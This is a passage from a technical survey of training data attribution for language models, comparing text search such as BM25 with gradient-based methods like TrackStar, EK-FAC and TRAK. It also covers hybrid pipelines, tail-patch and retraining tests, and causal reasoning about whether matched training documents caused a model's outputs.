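Hidden states and the original embedding model predicted almost nothing on the first three datasets, which contain mixed instructions. Both did much better on SafeRLHF, where the responses are either safe or unsafe, so this broad distinction probably explains much of the effect. On that dataset, the original embedding model also beat AirRep and LoGra at a simpler task, retrieving examples with the same safety label as the query (90.6%, against 87.2% and 83.2%). Sun and colleagues suggest that AirRep did worse because its training data contained no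 harmful text.

Most of AirRep's improvement over GTE-Small came from training the encoder. Its lead over LoGra came mostly from the weighted average, since AirRep scored 19.82 with an ordinary average, only slightly above LoGra. The weighted average helps on the LDS because the LDS tests predictions about groups of examples. It would help less in finding the single document behind an answer.

Results on one measure also don't always carry over to another. *LoRIF* (2026) finds that, across gradient-based methods, a high LDS goes with a high *tail-patch score*, the change in an output's probability after one more training step on the retrieved documents. RepSim doesn't follow this pattern, so its LDS is a poor guide to its tail-patch score.

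AirRep takes time to train but then scores examples quickly. Even counting training time, a version that matches LoGra at a similar vector size becomes faster after about 475,000 examples. In 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor, it can score over 100 million examples, compared with about 2 million for LoGra. At that rate, the 3.1 billion documents in OLMo 2's pretraining data would take about a month, or more if they are longer than the test examples. However, Sun and colleagues tested AirRep only on fine-tuning data.

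The same encoder, trained on results from the 0.5-billion-parameter model, also worked about as well as the best gradient-based methods for Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters. This saves a great deal of computation, but AirRep gives all these models the same ranking. So it can show which examples tend to help models of this family, but not why one of them gave an answer that the others didn't.

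*Influcoder*, a 2026 successor, avoids the thousands of fine-tuning runs by training its encoder on one model's gradient rankings. It reports scoring examples 35 times faster than by computing those gradients, with competitive results on toxicity filtering and factual attribution. But the encoder probably also learns the gradients' mistakes, including those caused by saturation, whereas AirRep learns from the results of training a model on the data.

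## What is gained by combining text search with signals from the model?

A *two-stage pipeline* first uses text search, which can cover trillions of tokens with little compute, to select perhaps a few thousand candidates. It then ranks only those candidates with a model-based score that takes more compute. This adds information from the model that text search lacks, without the need to compute a gradient for every document, as gradient-based methods otherwise require.

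The second stage can move a misleading candidate down the list, but it can't recover a document that the first stage left out. If the search finds 30% of the documents that influenced an output, the pipeline can't find more than 30%, however good the second score is. (The FTRACE tests avoided this problem by adding every correct document to the candidates, which is possible only when someone already knows which documents are correct.)

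### TF-IDF filtering and query batching

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC, which needs fitting only once per model. The remaining obstacle was computing the training gradients. Doing this for the whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, and the simplest approach would repeat it for every query.

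Their first solution was a word filter that kept the 10,000 highest-scoring training sequences for each query. They call this TF-IDF filtering, but the formula is a variant of BM25 that depends only on whether a sequence contains a token, not how often. The score is in effect the sum of the IDFs (rarity weights) of the tokens that the sequence shares with the query. The formula needed no length normalisation because every sequence had 512 tokens.

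Their alternative was *query batching*. A training sequence's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so a program can compute it once, compare it with the gradients of many queries, and discard it. But the query gradients must all stay in memory. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, each query's gradient is a matrix of M × P numbers. Grosse and colleagues replaced it with a *rank-32 approximation*, the product of two thin matrices that together hold 32 × (M + P) numbers. With 8,000 inputs and 32,000 outputs, this reduces 256 million numbers to 1.28 million. The compression barely changed the influence scores and allowed hundreds of queries to fit in memory.

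Batching avoids the word filter but still requires computing a gradient for each training sequence, so the team searched only part of the corpus. They estimated that, for most queries, they would have to scan about 5 million unfiltered sequences to find ten as influential as the filter's best ten. The filter's ten came from 10,000 candidates, which required 500 times fewer gradients. To be safe, the team scanned at least 10 million sequences, or about 5 billion tokens, in their other experiments.

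### What a word filter discards

A word filter works well for finding a few influential examples, but it gives a biased picture of what influenced an output. The sentence "Most Polish scientists of the nineteenth century came from the country's largest city" shares no words with "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", so its score is zero. Even if it influenced the answer more than any other document, the pipeline would never compute its gradient.

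Grosse and colleagues also caution that if two queries have different influential sequences, the model may have learned the two answers in different ways, or the filter may have selected different candidates because the queries use different words.

The bias probably gets worse as models grow. In one of the team's examples, an AI assistant rejects a deal between its "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" modules because it would encourage "a race to the bottom". For an 810-million-parameter model, the top training passage was a comment about parody and misinformation that contained the same phrase. For the 52-billion-parameter model, it was a discussion of how to stop a cleaning robot from damaging floors while it explores. This passage is much closer to the assistant's reasoning but shares only scattered words with its response, such as "harm" and "reward". Larger models also showed more influence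 between languages, which a word filter would mostly hide.

*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro et al., 2026) measured how much a filter would lose. For each of 100 prompts, paired with the model's response, the study ranked 100,000 training documents by BM25 and by EK-FAC. With the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents. BM25's top 1,000 contained 28% of the documents in EK-FAC's top 100, while EK-FAC's top 1,000 contained 34% of those in BM25's.

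The team uses this asymmetry to argue for retrieving documents with BM25 and refining the results with influence scores. But the lower figure limits such a pipeline. If it kept BM25's top 1,000 documents, it would lose 72 of the 100 that EK-FAC ranks as most influential. That is still much better than a random selection, which would lose 99. Some of the 72 may not matter, because EK-FAC is an approximation and because the team ranked documents by the size of their influence, regardless of whether they made the response more or less likely.

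The second stage can remove irrelevant results. For a prompt about opening locked doors, BM25's third result was about Scrum, a method of managing software projects, but EK-FAC ranked it 9,772nd.

How much a word filter loses also depends on what the model learned. Sindlinger and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they follow a grammatical rule, and checked whether each method retrieved training sentences that illustrate the rule. For reflexive pronouns such as "herself", BM25 was right every time, while influence functions reached only 30%. BM25 matched the best influence method on one other rule but did worse on the rest. For sentences with "there is", influence functions reached 86%. This may be because BM25 can search for a reflexive pronoun as a word, while other rules depend on how words combine.

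The first stage can compare vectors instead of matching words. *FastIF* (2020) selects candidates by nearest-neighbour search and reports an 80-fold speed-up, though part of this comes from faster Hessian calculations. A text encoder trained on gradient rankings, such as *Influcoder*, could also select candidates. Either method would still discard documents whose vectors are far from the query's, but it could keep a document that shares no words with the query.

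### Adding hidden states to text retrieval

*Fusion*, another way to combine the two kinds of evidence, gives every document a text score and a model score, then adds them with some weighting. It excludes no documents in advance, but the model score must take little enough compute to calculate for the whole collection.

*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tested fusion with 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. The researchers further trained nine chat models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and on altered versions of them. They asked the models short questions about the articles, and each method had to find the source of the answer. A paraphrase of the article or an article on an unrelated subject that hides the same facts counted as correct. *Anti-documents*, which keep most of an article's wording but remove the facts, counted as wrong.

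The team also disguised the questions by replacing many of their words with unrelated ones, framing them as role-play, surrounding them with irrelevant text, or asking them indirectly.

Nine of the eleven baselines compare text embeddings, and the other two use MinHash, which estimates how many short phrases two texts have in common. MinHash never found the source for more than 0.5% of questions, unsurprisingly, because an answer of a few words overlaps very little with a long article even if the article contains it. BM25 doesn't have this problem and would probably match the invented names in undisguised questions. The team didn't test it, so the results can't show whether model signals improve on good word search.

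*SteerFuse* combines SBERT, a text-embedding model, with the traced model's hidden states. It represents a document by the average of its last-layer hidden states, and an answer by the sum of the output-matrix rows for its tokens. Since these rows turn hidden states into token scores, the similarity between the two representations roughly measures how highly the model scores the answer's tokens as it processes the document.

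*ScoringModel* is a small network that learns to match answers with articles, using hidden states, text embeddings or both. The team trained it on 80% of the articles, with anti-documents as wrong answers, and tested it on the rest. The table shows how often a correct document was in the top ten. The baseline column uses the best of the eleven for each model and type of question:

| Questions | Best baseline | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
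|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Words replaced | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

SteerFuse's average score is five points above the best baseline's, but it improved on the better of its own two components by only two points. Li and colleagues attribute about 96% of the benefit of fusion to SBERT. These figures are hard to reconcile with the results for individual models. On undisguised questions, SteerFuse scores within 1.2 points of SBERT alone for five of the nine models, but about twice as high for the other four. With Qwen3-8B, for example, SteerFuse scores 76.4% and SBERT 39.7%. A small correction to SBERT shouldn't double its success rate, so Li and colleagues may have scored the baselines differently for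 those four models.

The same problem could inflate ScoringModel's lead. On disguised questions, ScoringModel beat the best baseline by an average of 7 points for the first five models and 21 points for the other four.

A further test gives better evidence for fusion. Adding SBERT's score to ScoringModel's raised the average by 5.5 points over the better of the two alone, and by 9.5 points on role-play questions. Hidden states were most useful when the team had replaced words in the question. On those questions, a ScoringModel that used only hidden states found more than three times as many sources as one that used only text embeddings.

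Unlike plain search, ScoringModel needs training examples that pair answers with their sources. Li and colleagues had these pairs because they had invented the articles. For an ordinary pretraining corpus, the pairs are unknown, and finding them is the purpose of the search. The team also cautions that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer, not that it caused the answer.

### Training a model to name its source

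Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, trained models to report which dataset an answer came from. They gave each dataset its own tag and trained on two versions of every example, one ordinary and one with a debug token before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the answer. When a new prompt includes the debug token, the model ends its answer with a tag. Otherwise it answers normally.

They tested two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets: TOFU (questions about invented authors), ChatDoctor (medical questions), BeaverTails (safety), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and WMDP (multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge). For comparison, they traced the answers of models trained without tags, using BM25, SBERT, ROUGE-L (which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order) and a separate 1-billion-parameter classifier. The table shows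 how often each method named the right dataset for held-out questions with Llama 3:

| Method | TOFU | ChatDoctor | BeaverTails | TruthfulQA | WMDP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 82.4% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 15.2% | 0% | 58.0% |
| ROUGE-L | 96.6% | 98.8% | 95.5% | 81.1% | 100% | 94.4% |
| SBERT | 99.5% | 96.8% | 97.2% | 61.0% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Classifier | 99.0% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 92.1% | 100% | 98.0% |
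| DebugLM | 98.6% | 97.5% | 98.6% | 84.8% | 100% | 95.9% |

BM25's low average comes mainly from two datasets. Mo and colleagues attribute its failure on WMDP to short outputs. But ROUGE-L identified the right dataset every time on WMDP, so the problem may be how the BM25 software handles very short answers.

DebugLM had a clearer advantage when the team turned two of the other datasets into multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers. It remained accurate, while the accuracy of the text-matching methods fell sharply. Mo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has learned where its knowledge came from. However, a model can often guess the dataset from the question, even if the answer is one letter. The separate classifier's slightly higher average in the main test also suggests that recognising the type of question is enough to identify the dataset. A model might produce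 the ChatDoctor tag even if it answered a medical question from its pretraining. Removing a dataset and retraining would test whether the tags reflect which data influenced the answers.

Unlike text search, DebugLM also requires the developer to add tags during training, so it can't trace the answers of a model that was already trained without them. It normally identifies a dataset rather than a document. The team got good results with 199 tags for individual authors in TOFU, but acknowledges that the method may not work with millions of overlapping sources.

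### What each method costs

The figures below come from different corpora and machines, so they give only a rough comparison:

| Method | Storage | Work per query | Needs model weights? | Needs training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | 7 bytes per token | 19 milliseconds to count a phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens | No | No |
| Infini-gram mini | 0.44 times the size of the text | 0.4 to 25 seconds to count a string in 17 terabytes | No | No |
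| BM25 with Elasticsearch | About twice the size of the text | No comparable figure | No | No |
| EK-FAC, 1-billion-parameter model | No gradient index | 16 GPU-hours for 100,000 documents | Yes | No |
| BM25's top 1,000, then EK-FAC | BM25 index | About 10 GPU-minutes, if time is proportional to the number of documents | Yes | No |
| TrackStar, 8-billion-parameter model | 87 terabytes for 160 billion tokens | About 24 trillion multiplications | Yes | No |
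| SteerFuse | At least two vectors per document | Comparison with every stored vector | Yes | Only to tune the weighting |
| ScoringModel | At least one vector per document | Comparison with every stored vector | Usually | A small separate network |
| DebugLM | No index | One extra token | Yes | Yes, on tagged data |

TrackStar's index uses about 540 bytes per token of text, nearly 80 times as much as infini-gram's. Better compression can narrow this gap. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a newer method called LoRIF stores 64 numbers per layer for each document instead of 1,024, and has extended gradient-based attribution to models with 70 billion parameters.

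The number of queries also affects which approach takes less compute. Chang and colleagues had to compute 365 million gradients before they could search their index, but could then reuse it for every query. A pipeline that scores 1,000 new candidates per query would compute that many gradients only after 365,000 queries. For someone investigating a handful of outputs, filtering takes far less compute, though it may miss most of the influential documents.

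## Do the documents that state a fact also change what the model predicts?

BM25 is good at finding documents that state a fact, but training on such a document may barely change the model's answer. Chang and colleagues pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model, then searched its entire pretraining corpus with BM25, Gecko (a text-embedding model), and TrackStar (their own gradient-based method). BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the facts, but TrackStar's passages had more effect on the model's predictions.

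### How TrackStar scores a passage

TrackStar compares the gradient of a training passage with the gradient of a query, but it corrects and compresses both first. For a text z with gradient g(z), it computes

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (g(z) / √V)

The score is the cosine similarity between G(d) for the passage and G(q) for the query. The passage's gradient covers all its tokens, while the query's covers only the answer. Both leave out the embedding layer, where gradient similarity partly reflects shared words.

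The division by √V is the *optimiser correction*. V is an estimate of each parameter's average squared gradient, which the training algorithm, Adafactor, already keeps. Suppose one parameter's gradient is usually around 100 and another's is around 1. A gradient of 100 is ordinary for the first, but 5 is unusual for the second. Dividing each by its usual size turns them into 1 and 5, so the unusual one counts for more.

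P is a *random projection*, which compresses the gradient while roughly preserving dot products. Chang and colleagues group the model's layers into eight blocks and separate the attention and feed-forward parts of each, which gives 16 gradient matrices. They multiply each matrix by random matrices on both sides to get a 64 × 64 grid, for 65,536 numbers in all. The optimiser correction has to come before the projection, because each number afterwards mixes many parameters.

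R takes the place of the Hessian. It records the directions in which compressed gradients tend to be large, and multiplying by R^(−1/2) shrinks those directions. Because both texts get this factor, their dot product contains R⁻¹, like the inverse Hessian in influence functions. TrackStar mixes two versions of R:

R = λ R_queries + (1 − λ) R_training

The query version corrects for templates that many queries share, such as "is located in the following country:". Without it, passages that resemble the template would score well whatever the country or place. Chang and colleagues set λ to 0.99 for the pretraining corpus, so that R shrinks roughly the 1,000 strongest directions the queries share.

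Finally, cosine similarity divides each vector by its length, a step called *unit normalisation*. This stops passages with very large gradients, which are often long and irrelevant, from ranking highly for every query.

In separate tests of the parts on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, unit normalisation mattered most, raising the MRR of a plain gradient comparison from 0.064 to 0.266. Adding the optimiser correction brought it to 0.300, and adding an ordinary R instead brought it to 0.290. Using both gave 0.295, so they seem to have much the same effect. Mixing the queries into R raised the MRR to 0.365.

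### The search of the pretraining corpus

The model trained for two passes over C4, a filtered collection of English web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. The queries were 5,415 facts from TREx, both rare and common, written as prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". Each method searched for the sources of the correct answer, even for the 29% of facts the model got wrong.

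C4 has no labels for which passages state a fact, so a second language model labeled the text, three sentences at a time. In a manual check, its false positive rate was 13% and its false negative rate was 11%.

To measure influence, Chang and colleagues introduced the *tail-patch score*:

1. Record the probability that the finished model gives to the correct answer.
2. Train the model for one more step on a single retrieved passage, with the same settings as in pretraining.
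3. Measure the change in the answer's probability.
4. Do this separately for each of the top ten passages, always starting from the finished model, and average the changes over passages and queries.

If a step on one passage raises the probability of "Warsaw" from 40% to 42%, that passage scores +2 percentage points. The table shows the results for C4. The two plain gradient methods include the optimiser correction but not R:

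| Method | Tail-patch score (points) | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | +2.11 | 0.338 | 0.515 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | +1.95 | 0.252 | 0.393 |
| BM25 | +0.83 | 0.687 | 0.845 |
| Gecko | +0.54 | 0.636 | 0.826 |
| Gradient dot product | +0.04 | 0.003 | 0.015 |

BM25 had twice TrackStar's MRR, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer two and a half times as much. BM25's passages still raised it, so documents that state a fact can change what the model predicts, though they aren't the documents with the most effect.

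### Sentences that state the fact

BM25's lower tail-patch score could simply reflect its mistakes, since some of its top ten passages don't state the fact. The search of Wikipedia sentences helps to rule this out, because TREx labels the sentences that state each fact. There are 2.5 of them per fact on average. The table compares them with the sentences that each method chose:

| Sentences | MRR | Tail-patch score, top ten | Tail-patch score, top one |
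|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as stating the fact | – | +0.52 | +0.89 |
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41 | +0.81 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31 | +0.94 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90 | +1.90 |

Even the labelled sentences changed the model's predictions less than the text TrackStar selected did, although TrackStar ranked a labelled sentence in its top ten for only half of the facts. TrackStar's selections still had a larger effect than the labelled sentences when the team reworded the prompts in two other ways.

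Part of this gap comes from facts that the model already answered correctly. On those facts, a step on a labelled sentence added 0.32 points and a step on one of TrackStar's sentences added 0.69, which is 2.2 times as much. On facts the model answered wrongly, where there was more room for improvement, the steps added 1.10 and 1.42 points, so TrackStar's advantage shrank to a factor of 1.3.

These sentences also come from a separate dataset, not the model's training corpus, although C4 may contain some of them. The experiment therefore shows which sentences would change the model now, but not which ones the model learned the fact from.

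### What the influential passages contain

Chang and colleagues examined TrackStar's top ten passages from C4 for each fact. For moderately common facts, close to 40% of the passages stated the fact. Another 40% at least partly matched the name of one of the fact's two entities. Across all facts, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer.

Many of the other passages seem to support a general expectation about the answer. For example, a page that often mentions English may make "English" more likely after any question about a language. For the prompt "Disneyland is named after", the top passage explains that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. It doesn't mention "Disneyland" or "Walt Disney", but it supports the expectation that places are often named after people.

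Partial name matches can give the model a basis for guessing. For the language that Lars Johansson speaks, the top passage was a family history of Lars Johan Larsson, who married Sofia Johansdotter. It never mentions Swedish, but it links the name "Lars" with other Scandinavian names. For the birthplace of Jean-Baptiste Forest, the top passage described a different Jean-Baptiste, who turned the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* into animated images. "Paris" would be a reasonable guess for someone with a French name.

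Other passages supply one step of an inference. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, for example, one passage was a biography that gave his birthplace as Amsterdam.

Some results are noise. For a query about the city where Cadillac was formed, TrackStar's top passage advertised a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia. Chang and colleagues suspect that long or repetitive passages accumulate similarity over many tokens, while better passages get low scores because of saturation. An unexpected result is therefore not necessarily a discovery about how the model learned.

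The labels can also be wrong. The team also traced the answers marked incorrect, and found passages stating 28.5% of them. Many of these answers were correct alternatives. For example, the model said that Ricky Gervais works as an actor, while the dataset's answer was "comedian".

### Do support and influence converge in larger models?

Chang and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia search with models of 154 million and 1 billion parameters, and at several points during training. TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and the amount of training. In their conference slides, they interpret this to mean that better models rely more on documents that state individual facts.

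That is plausible, but a better model may also have gradients that are easier to compare, which would raise TrackStar's MRR even if the model relied on the same documents. On the other hand, because the gradients were compressed, the experiment may understate how closely influence and support align in the 8-billion-parameter model. Its results were still improving at 65,536 numbers per gradient, while those for the two smaller models had begun to level off. Even so, influence and support remained far apart in the 8-billion-parameter model.

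This trend is compatible with the finding by Grosse and colleagues that influential passages share less wording with the output in larger models, because a passage can support an answer without matching its wording.

### What one added step can show

Pretraining the 8-billion-parameter model again without selected passages would take too much compute, so the tail-patch score instead measures the effect of training the model further on them. The two methods can give different results. Suppose an early document raised the probability of "Warsaw" from 5% to 60%, and later ones raised it to 99%. Another training step on the early document can add at most one percentage point, even though that document caused most of the original increase. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the related point that the most influential examples in a model's past training aren't necessarily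 the best ones to train it on next.

The added step also differs from the original pretraining steps, which each used a batch of 1,024 sequences. A tail-patch step uses one passage, which therefore determines the whole update. And a passage scores just as high if it makes "English" more likely after every question about language, because the score doesn't measure whether other predictions change.

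Another concern is that TrackStar ranks passages by nearly the same quantity that the test measures. An Adafactor step on passage d moves each parameter by roughly −η gᵢ(d) / √Vᵢ. To a first approximation, the loss on the query then changes by

−η Σ gᵢ(q) gᵢ(d) / √Vᵢ

Before compression and the other corrections, TrackStar's score is based on

Σ gᵢ(q) gᵢ(d) / Vᵢ

Both sums add up the same products with different weights. BM25 doesn't use these products, so the test suits TrackStar better. But using them doesn't guarantee a high score. The gradient dot product in the C4 table uses the second sum almost directly, and its passages raised the answer's probability by only 0.04 points. The tail-patch score also measures the actual change in the model's prediction, not just the approximation. It is therefore useful evidence of the effect a passage would have now, but weaker evidence of the effect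 it had during training.

There is some support for using the tail-patch score as a stand-in for retraining. *LoRIF* finds that gradient-based methods with high tail-patch scores also tend to predict the results of retraining well. BM25 isn't gradient-based, so this result doesn't show whether the score is fair to it.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, ran a version of the test and got the opposite result. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and traced 25 sentences it generated. One gradient step on BM25's top ten passages changed a sentence's probability by an average of 57.0% of its original value, compared with 8.9% for TrackStar's passages and 8.8% for random ones.

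Several differences could explain this. Berdoz and colleagues traced whole sentences instead of short answers, and a small model's sentences may closely follow the wording of its training text, which BM25 finds well. They also trained on the ten passages together and counted falls in probability as well as rises. Their version of TrackStar left the queries out of R. This probably matters less, because the same omission lowered the tail-patch score only from 0.90 to 0.87 in Chang and colleagues' Wikipedia search. TrackStar's lead on short factual answers may therefore not extend to longer text.

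Berdoz and colleagues also checked their version of the score by removing passages and retraining. Removing the passages chosen by their own method, which scored highest in most of their tests, increased the loss most. However, this check covered only four sentences, all from models trained on literary texts.

Other papers define the score differently, so their results aren't comparable. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) takes one step on a batch of 128 retrieved examples and measures the change in log-probability. *STRIDE* subtracts the effect of a step on random documents, which is a useful control because any training step changes the model somewhat. Chang and colleagues don't report a random baseline. But the sentences TRAK retrieved in their Wikipedia search were almost all irrelevant, and a step on these lowered the answer's probability by only 0.02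 points, so the effect of an arbitrary sentence is probably small.

### Removing the documents and retraining

Removing training examples and retraining is practical with a small model and a fine-tuning dataset. *TRAK* describes such a test on FTRACE-TREx, the benchmark on which Akyürek and colleagues first found that BM25 beat gradient-based methods. The test used 50 facts that a 300-million-parameter mT5 model had learned during fine-tuning. For each fact, the researchers removed the 500 training examples that TRAK ranked highest, then fine-tuned the pretrained model again. They repeated this with BM25's top 500, and with all the examples labelled as stating the fact.

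Yu and colleagues based their 2026 retraining test, described earlier, on this one, but removed the same number of examples for each method. The table shows the falls in accuracy from both studies, in percentage points:

| Examples removed | Number removed, 2023 | Fall, 2023 | Number removed, 2026 | Fall, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK's choices | 17,914 | 34 | 11,522 | 8 |
| BM25's choices | 18,146 | 10 | 11,522 | 15 |
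| Labelled examples | 10,780 | 12 | 11,522 | 9 |

The 2023 result fits the tail-patch results. BM25 was much better at finding the labelled examples, but removing TRAK's choices did over three times as much damage. The paper suggests several reasons why the labelled examples mattered so little. Some labels may be wrong. A model can also combine facts, such as "The largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt", neither of which counts as a correct document for the question of which country the pyramid is in. Or it can learn a pattern, so a sentence that says a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian may help it work out that a person from Korea is Korean.

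Yu and colleagues did not reproduce TRAK's large effect in their 2026 replication. They computed its scores with one model, while the original test used an ensemble of ten, and averaging over several models had greatly improved TRAK in its developers' other experiments. They also removed fewer examples and left formatting tokens out of the scores. The standard error for BM25 was 5 points, so the results don't show that the examples it chose mattered more than TRAK's. But removing the examples chosen by a version of TRAK with log-odds gradients lowered accuracy by 40 points, so the replication still supports the broader finding that other examples can matter more than those that state the fact.

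The two studies also measured the drop in accuracy from different starting points. The 2023 test measured it from 100%, as if a model retrained on all the data would answer every question correctly. Yu and colleagues trained such models and found that they averaged 86%, because results vary from one training run to the next. If the earlier models varied as much, the drops of 10 and 12 points for BM25 and the labelled examples could have come from retraining alone. TRAK's drop would shrink to about 20 points, but its lead over the other two would stay the same.

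*TRAK* blames its method's low retrieval score on the benchmark, not the method. This is only partly convincing. The retraining test shows that the benchmark's labels are a poor guide to influence, but in their Wikipedia search, Chang and colleagues found that TRAK also failed both tests, with an MRR of 0.001 and no positive effect on the model's answers. They attribute much of this failure to the lack of unit normalisation and to a confidence correction that TRAK applies to whole examples instead of individual tokens.

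mT5 may have partly learned these facts before fine-tuning, because its pretraining data came from a web crawl that contains many Wikipedia pages. The small effect of removing the labelled examples therefore doesn't show that the model could learn the facts without any text that states them. The models in the retraining experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues started from scratch, which avoids this problem, and their accuracy also dropped only slightly.

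## What would show that a matched text caused an output?

Suppose a model writes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", and a search finds the same sentence on a page in its training data. To conclude that the model wrote the sentence because of the page, we need five claims to be true:

1. The page is in the corpus we searched.
2. The model trained on the page. Developers often filter and sample a corpus before training, and a public index may cover a different version of it.
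3. Training on the page made the sentence more probable. A page can't do this if the model already gives "Warsaw" a probability close to 1.
4. The effect lasted until the end of training. Later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier.
5. Without the page, the model would have been less likely to write the sentence.

The search shows only that the page is in the corpus. The hardest claim to check is that the model would not have produced the output without training on the page, because this concerns a model that doesn't exist. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that the usual completion test of memorisation doesn't check this claim, because it assumes that a model could never complete a passage without training on it. That assumption is reasonable for a long, complicated passage but not for a short or simple one.

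There are three common ways for a match to mislead us about the cause:

- **Common cause.** Curie's fame explains both why the page exists and why the model knows her birthplace. Thousands of other pages mention it, so the model would probably have learned it even if nobody had written this one.
- **Redundancy.** Several pages may each be enough to teach the fact. Removing one changes nothing because the others remain, although removing them all would change the answer.
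- **Learning from fragments.** The model may have pieced the fact together from pages that don't state it. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* tested a related effect in 2026. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that adding surrounding knowledge to the training data helped about as much as adding paraphrases.

### Two hundred documents that state one fact

Suppose 200 training documents state that Curie was born in Warsaw. Without them, the model would give "Warsaw" a probability of 5%. Suppose also that each document closes 3% of the remaining gap between the current probability and 95%. After n documents, the probability is

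p(n) = 0.95 − 0.90 × 0.97ⁿ

The table shows what happens if we remove some of the documents and retrain the model:

| Documents removed | Documents left | Probability of "Warsaw" | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 94.80% | – |
| 1 | 199 | 94.79% | 0.006 |
| 20 | 180 | 94.63% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 100 | 90.7% | 4.1 |
| 180 | 20 | 46.1% | 48.7 |
| 200 | 0 | 5.0% | 89.8 |

Removing any one of the 200 documents lowers the probability by only 0.006 points, which is far too little to detect. These individual effects add up to about 1.3 points, but removing all the documents together lowers the probability by 89.8 points. Someone who tested the documents one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't learned the fact from them.

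An incomplete search can lead to the same mistake. If a search finds 180 of the 200 documents, removing them still leaves "Warsaw" with a probability of 46%. "Warsaw" could easily remain the model's most likely answer, so a test that measures only accuracy might show no effect. This may partly explain why accuracy fell so little in some of the retraining experiments described earlier, which removed the sentences known to state a fact.

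A document's effect also depends on what else is in the corpus. Adding one of the 200 documents to a corpus that has none of them raises the probability by 2.7 points, about 430 times the effect of removing one from the full set. One way to divide the credit is to average each document's effect over every order in which the 200 could be added. The documents in this example are all alike, so each gets 0.45 points.

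### Do models do better on what their training data mentions often?

Early evidence came from comparing a model's accuracy with word counts in its training data. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested Pile-trained models on questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" They counted how often the first number occurs in the Pile, then compared accuracy for the most common and least common tenths of these numbers.

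With two worked examples in the prompt, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J answered 35.9% of the multiplication questions correctly. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most common numbers than for the least common ones. The gap was 16.8 points for addition, where the model was much more accurate overall. For converting decades to years, the gap disappeared with eight examples in the prompt, probably because the model only had to add a zero.

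Razeghi and colleagues say they make no causal claim. Round numbers such as 10 and 20 are probably both more common in text and easier to multiply, so accuracy would be higher on common numbers even if frequency had no effect. Ease of multiplication can't easily explain why accuracy was more than 20 points higher for 24 than for 23, but one pair of numbers is weak evidence. The counts also include every use of a number, such as in dates and prices, so they don't identify any page that taught the model to multiply.

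Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted documents closely related to each question, such as those that mention both Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were ten such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000.

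People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. The document counts are a rough measure of support. Kandpal and colleagues read one document for each of 300 questions and found that only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained some relevant information.

A common cause is still a problem for such comparisons. Kandpal and colleagues found that the counts for different corpora had rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a topic that is popular in one corpus is usually popular in the others. Counts from a corpus that a model never saw should therefore predict its accuracy almost as well as counts from its own training data.

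To test for causation, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4. They then chose 100 questions from each range of document counts, removed all the documents related to those questions, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many related documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally had few, because the first model already did badly on them.

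This is good evidence that the documents mattered as a group. But they made up about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The team tried to allow for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had removed. A better check would have compared these with questions whose documents were still there. The experiment also removed whole documents, including whatever else they contained about the topic. This could explain why the effect was larger than in the Wikipedia experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, which removed individual sentences.

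### Estimating causes without retraining

Statisticians have ways to estimate causal effects without running an experiment. One is to compare cases that are alike in everything else that affects the outcome. Suppose we want to know whether a sentence's presence in the corpus helps a model complete it, and we have equal numbers of sentences about famous and obscure people:

| People | Share of sentences in the corpus | Accuracy if the sentence is in the corpus | Accuracy if it isn't |
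|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 80% | 90% | 88% |
| Obscure | 20% | 32% | 30% |

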